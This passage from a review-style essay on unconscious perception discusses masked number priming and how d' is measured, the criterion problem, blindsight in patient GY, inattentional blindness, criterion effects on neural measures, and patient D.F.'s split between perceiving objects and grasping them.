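A study of lie detection shows how far this can mislead. In 2014, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that people who watched videos of suspects correctly judged who was lying 49.6 per cent of the time. But masked pictures of the liars sped up responses to words such as "deceitful", and the team concluded that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg then used the reaction times to predict which suspects had lied. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen,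 Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) reports that these predictions were right 50.6 per cent of the time, not significantly better than people's own judgments.

### Turning reaction times into d'

To compare the two tasks fairly, one has to measure both in the same way. Zerweck and her colleagues convert reaction times into guesses:

1. Find the person's median reaction time, so that half the trials are faster and half are slower.
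2. Guess that every faster trial was congruent and every slower trial incongruent.
3. Count the congruent trials among the faster half as hits, and the incongruent ones as false alarms.
4. Calculate d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ.

Suppose someone completes 128 congruent and 128 incongruent trials, and 71 of the congruent trials are faster than the overall median. Then 57 of the incongruent trials must be too. Classifying the faster trials as congruent gives a hit rate of 0.555 and a false-alarm rate of 0.445, so d' is about 0.28. Because the target is visible, guessing whether a trial was congruent amounts to guessing the prime's category. For example, if the target was 6 and the trial was congruent, the prime must have been larger than 5.

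The median split throws away information, because it treats a very fast response the same as one just below the median. Zerweck's team reply that the direct task also loses information, since participants press the same button whether they are nearly sure or barely leaning towards an answer. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, prefer to calculate d' from the distance between the two distributions of reaction times, which keeps more information.

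Whichever formula is used, reaction times vary for many reasons unrelated to the prime, such as how alert the person is or how quickly they recognise the target. By the data-processing inequality, reaction times can't contain more information about the prime than the internal state behind the effect, but they can contain less. A low d' calculated from reaction times therefore sets a minimum on how much information that state holds about the prime, but not a maximum. Guesses in the direct task are noisy too, but nobody knows whether they lose the same amount of information.

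### Three experiments with equal or better direct scores

Zerweck's team ran three experiments with this method. In the first, 18 students completed 256 trials of each task, with primes lasting 42 milliseconds. In the second, 20 people saw primes at eight levels of brightness. In the third, eight groups each saw primes of a different duration, from 10 to 80 milliseconds.

| Condition | Direct d' | Congruency effect | Indirect d' |
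|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 42 ms | 0.23 | 11.3 ms | 0.27 |
| Experiment 2, faintest primes with a reliable effect | 1.15 | 12.7 ms | 0.18 |
| Experiment 3, 40 ms | 0.17 | 11.8 ms | 0.17 |
| Experiment 3, 50 ms | 0.26 | 9.5 ms | 0.18 |

In the group with 40-millisecond primes, sensitivity (d') was the same in both tasks, so the results don't show that participants processed the primes unconsciously. The old standard would have led to that conclusion because their congruency effect was significant while their direct score was not significantly above chance.

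As the primes became easier to see, accuracy on the direct task rose above accuracy on the indirect task. At 80 milliseconds, people classified 75 per cent of primes correctly, while classifications based on their reaction times were correct on 55 per cent of trials. At one brightness level in the brightness experiment, people classified 61 per cent of primes correctly although the primes had no reliable effect on reaction times. That experiment mixed bright and faint primes, which may have made the faint ones easier to notice than they would have been alone. But the indirect task still had no advantage in the third experiment, which kept the duration the same for each person. The result was similar for a second direct task in that experiment, in which people judged whether the prime and target were congruent, which is what the median split predicts.

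Meyen and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of the 1998 study with 24 people and 256 trials per task, enough to detect a difference of 0.25 in d' between the tasks more than 95 per cent of the time. The congruency effect was 12 milliseconds, half the original size but highly significant. The d' was 0.26 on the direct task and 0.25 on the indirect task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.15 to 0.12, so any advantage for the indirect task was probably small.

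### Fifteen influential studies

Few older studies have published their individual reaction times, so Meyen's team worked out how to estimate the indirect d' from the summary statistics in the original papers. The main ingredient is t, the average congruency effect divided by its standard error:

d' ≈ t × √((q² + 4/K) / N) × c

N is the number of people and K is the number of trials each completed. q² compares variation between people with variation within each person, and c corrects for small samples. The square root is needed because t grows as researchers collect more data, even when the prime's influence on a single trial stays the same.

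In the 1998 study, the effect averaged 24 milliseconds across 12 people, with a standard deviation of 13.5 milliseconds, so t is 24 / (13.5 / √12), or about 6.2. With 512 trials, a q² of 0.0225 and a correction of about 0.93, this gives an indirect d' of 0.29. The lower of the two direct scores was 0.2, and the difference of 0.09 has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.35.

The team applied this method to 44 comparisons from 15 studies that had claimed better processing in the indirect task. The indirect task was significantly more sensitive in 8 comparisons and the direct task in 1, while the other 35 showed no significant difference. No study had a significant indirect-task advantage in every condition for which it claimed one.

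The 35 inconclusive comparisons do not prove that the two tasks were equally sensitive. The interval for the 1998 study includes fairly large advantages, and the team calculated that a study of that size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.25. The new experiments are much better evidence that the tasks were nearly equal in sensitivity, but only for numbers.

The eight positive comparisons are also more than chance would readily explain. If there were never a real difference, about one of 44 independent comparisons should favour the indirect task at that level of significance. But two choices favoured finding an advantage. Meyen's team deliberately set q² to the largest plausible value, which raises the indirect scores, and some of the original studies excluded people who did well on the direct test.

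There may still be real advantages with simpler stimuli. Meyen's team accept that a 2002 experiment by Thomas Schmidt, in which coloured primes affected pointing movements, showed a clear advantage when measured properly. They also mention a 1980 study of geometric shapes, though later studies have questioned it. Zerweck and her colleagues suggest that simple visual features may quickly reach the stages that prepare responses, while the meaning of a number needs slower processing. If so, the proposal could be right about colours even though the number experiments don't support it.

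### Short tests and lucky guessers

Many studies failed to find awareness partly because they did too little to test for it. Miguel Vadillo, David Shanks and their colleagues have argued that researchers often give the direct task too few trials, so a non-significant score is weak evidence that people were unaware. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies that averaged 82 trials in the direct task and 335 in the indirect task. Meyen's team demonstrated the problem with their own data. With all 24 people, the direct d' of 0.26 was significantly above 0. When the team kept only the first seven people and their first 112 trials, as in the 1998 study, d' rose to 0.31 but was no longer significant.

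The timing of the direct task also matters. Researchers often leave it until the end, when participants may be tired and discouraged by stimuli they can hardly see. If participants do worse than they could have done earlier, researchers will underestimate how much participants perceived during the main task.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing everyone and keeping only those who score at chance. This introduces an error called regression to the mean, which Shanks analysed in 2017. Suppose everyone in an experiment can classify the prime with 55 per cent accuracy and takes a 100-trial test. About 18 per cent of them will score 50 or less by luck. The average score in this group will be about 48, which looks like complete unawareness. But they are no worse at seeing the prime than anyone else, so it will affect their reaction times as much as everyone else's. If they took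 the test again, their average would return to about 55.

The same thing can happen when researchers select trials instead of people. After each trial, they often ask participants to rate their experience on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". They then analyse only the trials with the lowest rating. Because ratings are imperfect, some trials end up in that category by mistake.

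Schmidt and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the ratings were perfectly reliable. In signal detection theory, evidence about the prime varies randomly from trial to trial. On some trials it clearly favours one answer, and on others it falls near the middle, where people feel unsure and often guess wrong. This happens even to people who can usually tell the primes apart. In one of their experiments, people classified 59 per cent of primes correctly after choosing the lowest rating and 93 per cent after choosing the highest. They were right on 69 per cent of all trials, a d' of almost 1. A researcher who looked only at the lowest ratings would greatly underestimate how well people could distinguish the primes.

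This may not persuade someone who wants to know what a person experienced on a particular trial. The same flash might produce an experience on one trial and none on the next, and an overall d' cannot show which trials produced one. Schmidt and his co-authors concede that low ratings may pick out trials on which the prime was subjectively hard to see, but they deny that such ratings show that the prime was indistinguishable under those conditions.

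### When priming rises and visibility falls

Schmidt's group recommend looking for a double dissociation instead. The researcher varies something, such as the time between prime and mask, and tests whether the change increases priming while making the prime harder to identify. This method does not require anyone to be completely unaware of the prime.

Suppose that a single signal of strength x determines both how well people identify the prime and how strongly it affects their responses, and that neither ever decreases when x increases. If identification is worse in one condition than in another, x must be lower there, so priming cannot be stronger. If priming is stronger, at least one other factor must be involved.

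Dirk Vorberg and colleagues found this pattern in 2003 using metacontrast masking, where the mask fits closely around the prime without covering it. Priming grew steadily as the time between prime and mask increased, but under some conditions people became worse at identifying the prime, or became worse and then recovered. In another experiment, priming grew while identification stayed at chance.

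A double dissociation requires weaker assumptions than the alternatives. If a study finds priming with a direct score of 0, researchers have to assume that the direct task would have detected any relevant awareness. If it finds a higher d' in the indirect task than in the direct task, they have to put both tasks on the same scale and assume that the direct task is in principle at least as sensitive to the prime. A double dissociation requires neither, but researchers still have to assume that a stronger signal never reduces identification or priming. Stockart and colleagues note that some single-process models can also produce double dissociations, and that researchers may need a lot of data to tell a real one from noise.

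Even a genuine double dissociation may not reveal two levels of representation. In many of these experiments the mask is also the target, so a longer gap between prime and target gives the prime more time to prepare the hand. A weaker signal might then have a larger effect because it had more time to act. The effect would depend on both strength and time, but there could still be only one representation of the prime.

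Different reports about the same stimulus can also change in different directions. Schmidt's group describe a 2020 experiment by Koster and colleagues, who asked people what masked shapes looked like and turned their descriptions into rating scales. As the gap between shape and mask grew, people became better at identifying the shapes, while some of the ratings rose and others fell. Visibility therefore has more than one dimension, and priming that rises as one measure of visibility falls might still follow another.

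The number experiments show no double dissociation, because priming and identification both improved when Zerweck's team made the primes brighter or longer. According to Stockart and colleagues, researchers have so far found double dissociations mainly with fairly simple stimuli, so it is unclear whether the method would work for meaning.

### What 32 researchers agreed on

The joint statement by Stockart and colleagues contains ten recommendations, each approved by at least two thirds of the group, and nine issues they could not agree on. They recommend asking people what they experienced and also asking them a question with a right answer, because the two responses can conflict. The second question should be about the feature that is supposed to cause the effect. If the effect depends on whether a hidden number is larger than 5, researchers should ask whether it was larger than 5, not which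 number it was or whether anything appeared.

The group also want enough trials in both tasks, some trials with no prime, and an explanation of why regression to the mean could not have produced the result. Most of them prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale for reports of experience and would not count a "brief glimpse" as a lack of awareness. A minority object that someone may glimpse a flash without experiencing the relevant feature.

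Their advice to collect every measure on the same trial, where possible, is contentious. This lets researchers link each response to what the person said about that particular prime. But Schmidt's group had found that when people responded to the target, identified the prime and rated its visibility on every trial, they responded to the target 160 milliseconds more slowly. The double dissociation found with separate tasks also vanished, because priming now fell along with identification. Asking about the prime can therefore change the effect researchers are trying to explain.

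The group did not agree on two of the most important questions: whether researchers should look for double dissociations or continue to look for priming without awareness, and whether they must show that the indirect task is more sensitive than the direct one. Several studies have looked for this greater sensitivity and not found it. The group suggests that conscious perception may be producing the priming, or that converting reaction times into guesses may hide a real difference. They also say there is currently no definitive way to tell whether correct guesses about a prime that people deny seeing come from conscious or unconscious processing.

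### One weak signal may be enough

Equal sensitivity does not rule out the prime's influence. Different laboratories have repeatedly found the congruency effect, so the proposal's first claim, that the information affects behaviour, is secure. The second claim, that the highest level does not represent the prime, is harder to establish.

The bypass argument works only if behaviour contains more information about the prime than the highest level does. In Meyen's replication, the prime could be identified correctly from either guesses or reaction times on about 55 per cent of trials, which is roughly 0.007 bits of information. If deliberate answers draw only on the highest level, as the third claim says, that level must contain at least the 0.007 bits in the guesses. The reaction times contain measurably no more information than that, so no other route is needed to explain them. One weak signal,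 available to the highest level, could influence both the guess and the speed of the key press.

A defender of unconscious priming can reply that forced guesses also draw on levels below the highest. People may let an answer come to mind without knowing what prompted it, as Peirce and Jastrow's subjects perhaps did with differences in pressure they had not noticed. One weak signal would then still drive both the guesses and the priming, but it might never have reached the level from which people report what they see. The number experiments are compatible with this too. However, the gap between poor guesses and reliable priming is no longer evidence for it, because the gap came from measuring the two tasks differently. Whether the signal is unconscious depends on whether people who say they saw nothing had a faint experience of the prime.

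## Do people who report seeing nothing see something faintly?

People who say they saw nothing may have had no experience of the stimulus, or one too faint to mention. As Eriksen argued in 1960, what they say depends partly on how much evidence they require before saying "I saw it". Researchers call this requirement a criterion. The difficulty it causes is known as the criterion problem, and researchers now disagree about blindsight because of it as well.

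### One signal and one cautious rule

Suppose a person's visual system produces a signal each time they look at a screen. When the screen is blank, the strength of the signal varies around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When a faint stimulus appears, the strength varies just as widely around an average of 1, so d' is 1. The person is cautious and says "seen" only if the signal is stronger than 2. They will then miss most of the stimuli:

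P("not seen" when the stimulus is there) = Φ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.84

In return, they will say "seen" on only about 2 per cent of blank trials.

Now the experimenter shows two screens in a row, only one of which contains the stimulus, and the person has to choose which. They no longer need a criterion, because they can pick the screen that produced the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1. Because both signals vary, its standard deviation is √2:

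P(right choice) = Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76

On about 82 per cent of these trials, neither signal is stronger than 2, so the person would have called each screen blank if asked about it separately. They still choose the correct screen on 73 per cent of those trials.

A single signal supplies both this person's reports and their guesses. If the person lowered their criterion to 0.5, they would report 69 per cent of the stimuli, along with 31 per cent of the blanks. They would still choose the right screen 76 per cent of the time.

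The example doesn't settle whether the person experienced the stimulus, because it doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be to produce an experience. Fairly weak signals might produce faint experiences, or only signals above 2 might produce any, and the percentages would be the same either way. So when someone guesses well but denies seeing the stimulus, that isn't enough to establish either unconscious or conscious perception.

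### What people with blindsight can do

The best-known people who guess well about things they deny seeing have blindsight, which follows damage to V1. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes the most studied patient, known as GY. When he was eight, a traffic accident led to the loss of V1 in the left half of his brain, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. Because each half of the brain handles the opposite side of the visual field, GY lost his sight on the right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

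When researchers flash a bright spot in GY's blind field, he says he doesn't see it. But if they make him guess which way something is moving there, he can be right almost every time. He can also tell apart emotional expressions on faces. In another experiment, a black disc flashed three times during one of two short intervals. GY was very good at choosing the right interval, though he reported no awareness of the disc.

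When shown fast, high-contrast movement, some patients say they are aware that something happened but cannot say what it was like. This is called type 2 blindsight. The wording of the question also matters. GY's reports suggest a half-empty visual field when researchers ask what he has "seen", but a nearly complete one when they ask what he was "aware" of.

Some signals from the eye can reach other visual areas without passing through V1. One proposed route runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. Another runs from the thalamus, which normally relays signals to V1, straight to an area that responds to motion. Such routes could let visual information guide behaviour without V1, which is normally needed for sight. However, in some patients the guesses may depend on surviving islands of V1. Even a complete map of the routes would not show whether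 their signals produce an experience.

### The case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision, but that it is so poor and so unlike normal vision that they do not call it seeing. GY would then resemble the cautious person in the example. Measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey in 1998 partly support this. On their scale, 0 is a neutral criterion, halfway between the average signals for blank and stimulus trials. GY's criterion was about 2 when he answered yes or no, and about 0 when he chose between two intervals. Someone with a d' of 2 and a yes-or-no criterion of 2 would miss 84 per cent of stimuli but still choose the right interval 92 per cent of the time.

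For moving stimuli, GY's sensitivity was the same when he answered yes or no as when he chose between intervals, as it should be if both tasks use one signal. For still stimuli, he chose between intervals better than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for his criterion. He seemed to have a second signal that he could use only for guessing. But Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion for still stimuli might shift from trial to trial. The usual calculation assumes a fixed criterion, so these shifts would look like extra noise and make his yes-or-no sensitivity seem too low. They would not affect his choices between intervals, which need no criterion.

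GY also fails a test like the one with brand names, in which people must avoid an answer instead of giving it. Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked where it had not appeared. At high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62 per cent of the time. When they asked where it had appeared, he chose that location 64 per cent of the time. They concluded that he could not have seen the patch consciously, because he would then have avoided its location.

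Phillips suggests that GY followed a simple rule of choosing the location with the stronger signal and switching only after seeing the patch. GY's criterion for "seeing" was strict, so he would hardly ever switch. This is possible, but GY would have had to overlook the better rule of always choosing the location with the weaker signal, which needs no criterion. Phillips also asks his opponents why unconscious information, if it could guide GY's slow, voluntary choice, couldn't also guide the opposite one.

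### A criterion for experience itself

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but object that being aware of a flash cannot explain a correct answer about its features. They cite a patient who reported awareness on more than half of trials but performed at chance in four of five tasks.

Their main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment in which Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he could discriminate stimuli equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. General caution does not explain the difference, because he was just as willing to bet money on his answers about the blind side. But his bets on the blind side were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

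Phillips replies that equal scores need not come from similar experiences. A colour-blind person can identify a stop light by its position, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can identify it by its colour. GY may likewise have a stricter criterion on his blind side because his experience there is so unlike ordinary sight. Something similar can happen in people with healthy vision. Lau and Richard Passingham found that people identified a shape equally well whether the gap between it and its mask was 33 or 104 milliseconds, but reported seeing it less often at the shorter gap. At 33 milliseconds, the shape and mask fuse into what looks like one object. People can work out the shape from this blend but may hesitate to say they saw it.

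Michel and Lau think this explanation is ad hoc in GY's case unless Phillips can say what makes an experience less "visual" and what difference that makes. They point out that other people are bad at keeping separate criteria for different locations. People can also learn to use very unusual experiences, such as those from devices that turn images into touch or sound. Yet after years of experiments, GY still couldn't tell his good guesses from his bad ones on the blind side.

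They therefore distinguish two criteria. The response criterion is how strong a signal must be before a person says "seen". Fining people for false alarms can raise it without changing what they see. The perceptual criterion is how strong a sensory signal must be before it produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but this does not make people faintly experience elephants. In blindsight, signals could be strong enough to guide a guess but too weak to meet an unusually high perceptual criterion.

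Several findings suggest that the measured criterion can shift when perception changes. Researchers made mice more or less ready to respond to a stimulus by altering activity in V1, with little effect on sensitivity. They varied the alteration unpredictably from one presentation to the next, so the mice were unlikely to have adjusted a decision rule in time. Some illusions also change the measured criterion, including one in which sounds alter how many flashes people see.

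These findings make a perceptual criterion plausible, but they do not show that GY has an unusually high one. As Michel and Lau acknowledge, a person's answers alone cannot show which criterion has moved. Phillips prefers an account with one criterion because it is simpler, although he accepts that independent evidence for a perceptual criterion would remove this advantage. Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, add that unconscious perception would not require a second perceptual process, because the results of a single process could be only sometimes conscious.

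Michel and Lau ask what evidence would persuade a critic who treats every difference in criterion as a difference in willingness to report. On that view, no experiment could show that awareness differs between two conditions with equal sensitivity. The critic is then open to the charge of circularity too, because defining awareness by sensitivity makes every successful guess conscious by definition.

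### Experiments that avoid the criterion

Experimenters can avoid the criterion by asking people to compare two experiences instead of asking whether they had one. In 2015, Megan Peters and Lau showed people two intervals on each trial. One contained a masked patch of stripes and the other no patch, but the participants did not know this. They judged the tilt of the stripes in both intervals and then bet on the judgment they felt more confident about. If they had perceived the tilt unconsciously, they should have judged it better than chance but placed their bets at random. Peters and Lau found no evidence of this, since people who could judge the tilt could also bet successfully.

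Berger and Mylopoulos reply that people may have based their bets on a conscious hunch without consciously seeing the stripes. People may also have noticed something in one interval, which was enough for a good bet, without seeing its tilt.

Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, showed a stimulus in both intervals to address the possibility that people had noticed only that something was there. Each stimulus was a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, slightly out of line in one interval and exactly aligned in the other. Twelve people each completed about 1,900 trials. They judged the direction of the offset in both intervals, then chose the interval in which it was more visible. The team made the lines hard to see by masking them or by showing them for only 1 to 3 milliseconds.

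When the lines appeared for 0.98 milliseconds, people judged the direction correctly 55.1 per cent of the time, which was reliably above chance, but chose the interval with the offset only 46.8 per cent of the time. These interval choices were about four times as likely if people were performing at chance as if they were performing better than chance. With the shortest gap before a mask, people got 58.0 per cent of directions and 50.8 per cent of intervals right, but the data were too weak to show whether they were choosing intervals at chance.

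People who could judge the direction but not find the offset might seem to have perceived it unconsciously. However, someone with full access to their evidence would also do badly at finding it. Suppose the evidence in each interval is a number, negative for left and positive for right, and the person picks the interval whose number is further from 0. A tiny offset moves the number only slightly, so random variation often makes the aligned lines look more out of line than the others. If p is the probability of judging the direction correctly, then:

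P(right interval) = q² + (1 − q)², where q = Φ(z(p) / √2)

By this calculation, someone who judges 55.1 per cent of directions correctly would choose the correct interval 50.3 per cent of the time, and someone who judges 58.0 per cent correctly would choose it 50.6 per cent of the time. An experiment of this size could hardly distinguish either figure from chance, so near-random choices of interval do not show that people lacked access to the offset.

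To allow for this, Amerio's team compared the participants with simulated observers who made full use of their evidence. Making the simulated observers' visibility judgments noisier improved the predictions, but only very slightly for the best models. The models needed more noise to match people's choices in the hardest conditions than in the easiest, which suggests some loss of access. But when the lines appeared for 1.15 milliseconds, people judged the direction correctly on 61.9 per cent of trials where they chose the right interval and 53.3 per cent where they chose the wrong one. Their visibility judgments therefore seem to have drawn on some of the same evidence as their direction judgments. Amerio and colleagues conclude that they found signs of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence.

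Similar experiments have had mixed results. One found no unconscious perception of emotion in faces, while another found that people could unconsciously tell whether a rapid stream of pictures showed mostly living or non-living things.

The same pattern of denial and good guessing occurs in inattentional blindness, when people busy with a task fail to report an unexpected object in plain view. Nartker, Firestone, Egeth and Phillips found in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) that people who deny noticing the object can still answer questions about its features better than chance. They may have seen it faintly, or without attending to it enough to feel sure. But a defender of unconscious perception can say instead that the features influenced their guesses without producing an experience.

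### How the criterion changes measurements of the brain

Researchers often look for the brain activity behind consciousness by sorting trials according to whether people report seeing the stimulus. They treat activity on "seen" trials as conscious processing, and any remaining response to the stimulus on "unseen" trials as unconscious processing. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stricter criterion for reporting "seen" can inflate both measurements.

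The earlier example of the cautious person shows why. With a criterion of 2, the stimuli they call "not seen" produce signals with an average strength of 0.71. If they lower the criterion to 0.5, only the weakest signals stay in the "not seen" group, and its average falls to −0.14. The average for "seen" stimuli also falls, from 2.53 to 1.51, because that group now includes weaker signals. A researcher who compared the two conditions would find more conscious and more unconscious processing with the higher criterion, although the signals were the same in both.

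Fahrenfort's team tested this by recording electrical activity from the scalp while 16 people looked for a square in a rapid stream of line patterns. People lost 3 cents for every square they missed in some blocks, and 10 cents for every false alarm in others. Their criterion for reporting a square moved from −0.30 in the first kind of block to 0.73 in the second, while their sensitivity (d') changed only from 2.12 to 2.39. The team then trained a program to detect from the recordings whether a square had appeared. The program did better on trials from the blocks that penalised false alarms, but only when the team sorted the trials by response.

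A second experiment, with 26 people, used the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed the scale using participants' own descriptions, to capture weak experiences that a choice between "seen" and "unseen" might miss. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced typical blindsight results in a patient known as GR, but Overgaard has since counted this study among those in which apparently unconscious effects disappeared when people used the scale.

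Fahrenfort's team told participants to rate only what they experienced, whatever feedback they received, but penalties still moved the criterion for choosing anything above "no experience" from −0.59 to 0.60. Again, d' changed much less. People can therefore rate the same experience as "no experience" in one setting and "brief glimpse" in another. A scale with more ratings lets people describe what they saw in more detail, but they still have to decide how much experience each rating requires.

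In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard object that punishment can distort almost any psychological test. If experimenters fined people for extraverted answers on a personality test, they would look introverted. Sandberg and Overgaard also criticise an instruction to choose "no experience" only when completely convinced that there was no square, because people following it would report their confidence instead of their experience. They add that they never claimed the scale was free of criterion effects, and that comparing clearer with less clear experiences can be useful even if the size of the difference depends on the criterion.

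In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort's team reply that they gave only truthful feedback, and that similar shifts occur without punishment when the frequency of stimuli changes. They also quote a published definition of the lowest rating, which excludes even the "faintest sensation" that anything appeared. The rating can serve as evidence of unconscious processing only if people apply it in this sense.

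Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the experiment does not show how far ratings shift in ordinary use. But even a small shift matters when researchers claim that people had no experience at all. If people give the lowest rating to a few faint experiences, those experiences could account for a small effect attributed to unconscious processing.

### What would remain in dispute

In *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips imagines that every researcher follows the recommendations of Stockart and colleagues. He expects this to settle some cases, but in many others he expects that people will deny an experience while answering better than chance, and that researchers will still disagree about what this means. They could agree on a person's sensitivity (d') and criterion for reporting an experience, but disagree about which one reflects what the person experienced.

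Phillips thinks progress depends on theory. Researchers would have to decide whether perceptual and response criteria are distinct, and whether deliberate actions can express a person's point of view as well as reports do. They also disagree about whether experience requires access. Berger and Mylopoulos are more hopeful about experiments, and propose looking for a test that doesn't depend on the criterion and rules out hunches.

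The proposal about levels has different problems depending on whether Phillips is right about blindsight. If he is, the proposal's second claim fails for blindsight, because the content did reach the level that supports experience. Patients would fail to report it because their criterion for reporting is strict, not because the representation is missing. The same would be true of a hidden number that people saw faintly.

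If Michel and Lau are right, the content never reached the highest level, as the proposal predicts. But then GY's correct choices count against the third claim, as Peirce and Jastrow's guesses did. A defender can again reply that guessers do not control what sways their answers. This reply has more support in GY's case, because the information apparently drew him to the striped patch even when he was trying to choose the other location.

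Type 2 blindsight suggests that the answer may differ for different parts of the same content. A patient can be aware that something moved and guess its direction correctly without being aware of that direction. Such a patient may represent the movement at the highest level and its direction only lower down. If so, the proposal would explain why the patient cannot report the direction despite consciously experiencing the movement.

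## How far through the brain does unreported information travel?

If "the highest level" means the last stage that information reaches before a response, unreported information should never reach the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that researchers usually place at the end of the anatomical sequence. The hidden numbers that activated the motor cortex count against this reading, but practice could have linked those numbers directly to the hand, bypassing the areas where people decide what to do.

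### From the eye to the hand

The best-known evidence that visual information can take a separate route to the hand comes from a patient, D.F., who nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that she could still see colours and textures fairly well afterwards, but could no longer recognise objects by their shape. She couldn't even tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area.

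D.F.'s hand nevertheless adjusted to shapes she could not describe. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) recounts a test with a slot set at different angles. D.F. could not say how the slot was tilted or show its tilt by turning a card, but when she reached out to post the card, she began turning it the right way as soon as her hand moved. *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) reports a similar result with blocks. D.F. opened her finger and thumb wider when reaching for wider blocks. But when she tried to show a block's width with the same finger and thumb, her answers bore no relation to it, so her problem was not just that she lacked words for what she saw.

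Melvyn Goodale and David Milner explained this by dividing the visual cortex beyond V1 into two pathways. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain into the temporal lobe and supports perception, recognition and memory. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and guides movements as people make them. D.F.'s brain scans largely fit this account. She had lost, on both sides, the part of the ventral stream that responds to the shapes of objects, but a parietal area involved in grasping still became active when she picked things up. Another patient, R.V., had the opposite problem after damage to both parietal lobes. R.V. could easily tell irregular objects apart but gripped them so badly that they often slipped.

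The information that guided D.F.'s hand was limited and short-lived. When experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to mime picking it up, her grip no longer matched its width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the block after 30 seconds. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time and was otherwise wrong by about 90 degrees. Milner suggests that her dorsal stream could follow one main line but not combine two. In healthy people, magnetic pulses over the parietal grasping area disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses over the ventral shape area disrupted only delayed ones.

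Critics have questioned how clean the division is. D.F. also has damage in her dorsal stream, and she reaches inaccurately for things at the edge of her vision. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, point out that this inaccuracy could result from the dorsal damage, or could mean that some movements need the ventral stream. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new volunteers and found that she posted cards slightly less accurately and chose poorer places to grip smooth, pebble-like shapes. But her judgements of shape were far more impaired than her movements.

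Thomas Schenk posed a more serious challenge in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn* (2012). He used a mirror so that D.F. saw a block where there was nothing to touch, and her grip stopped matching its width. He argued that she normally made up for her poor sight by using what she had felt when touching the blocks on earlier trials. Whitwell and his co-authors reply that closing one's fingers on empty space is a pretend grasp, which relies on perception of the object, as a delayed grasp does. As evidence, they note that healthy people's grips in such tasks resemble the ones they use to show an object's width. *Still holding after all these years* (2019) also maintains that the ventral stream is critical for perceiving shape but not for guiding skilled movements.

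The difference between D.F.'s perception and her grasping has survived these criticisms, although her grasping is not quite normal. This difference supports the idea of a bypass, but not the idea that unreported information stops early. The width of the block affected the muscles of her hand, which are at the end of the sequence. Information about the width seems to have missed the ventral stream and the areas that depend on it, but these are not later than the areas that control a grasp.

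### Sums and scenes

Guiding a hand requires little of what people usually call thought. Some experimenters have claimed that the brain can also use hidden stimuli in calculation and other complex processes that normally involve parietal and prefrontal areas. If so, unreported content must often travel far through the brain.

In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed one eye a problem such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for up to two seconds, while changing patterns shown to the other eye kept people from seeing it, a method called continuous flash suppression. People then named a visible number faster if it was the answer to the hidden problem. This happened with subtraction but not with addition, which is easier.

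A reanalysis of the raw data from 16 people reproduced the original calculations but found little support for the conclusion. Some target numbers take longer to name than others, and the original analysis had not allowed for this. When the reanalysis did, a model with an effect of the hidden subtractions predicted the data only slightly better than a model without one. When the reanalysis included the additions, the best model had no such effect. When one number primes another, people usually respond faster if the two are close, but here they didn't respond faster when the visible number was close to the answer. The reaction times barely helped to predict whether the visible number had been the answer. A program trained on them was right 50.9 per cent of the time, and a simple median split 53.1 per cent.

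An attempt to repeat the experiment with 94 people first seemed to show unconscious addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the original result. The researchers then found a coding error, and the corrected data showed neither effect. They retracted their paper.

Claims about scenes are also poorly supported. Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported in 2011 that hidden pictures became visible sooner if they contained an object that did not belong in the scene, so people seemed to have related the object to its surroundings before seeing either. Other researchers failed to reproduce this result, and Mudrik later co-wrote a failed replication of a related effect.

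Five experiments published in 2025 tested the simpler question of whether people can unconsciously register that two objects go together. People saw a related pair, such as a camera and a tripod, or an unrelated pair, such as fireworks and chewing gum, and then judged whether a second, visible pair was related. When 12 people could see the first pair, they took 1,419 milliseconds on average to answer if the pairs were both related or both unrelated, and 1,583 if only one was related. When masks hid the first pair from another 25 people, the averages were 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds. These data were about 34 times as likely if the hidden pair had no effect as if it had one.

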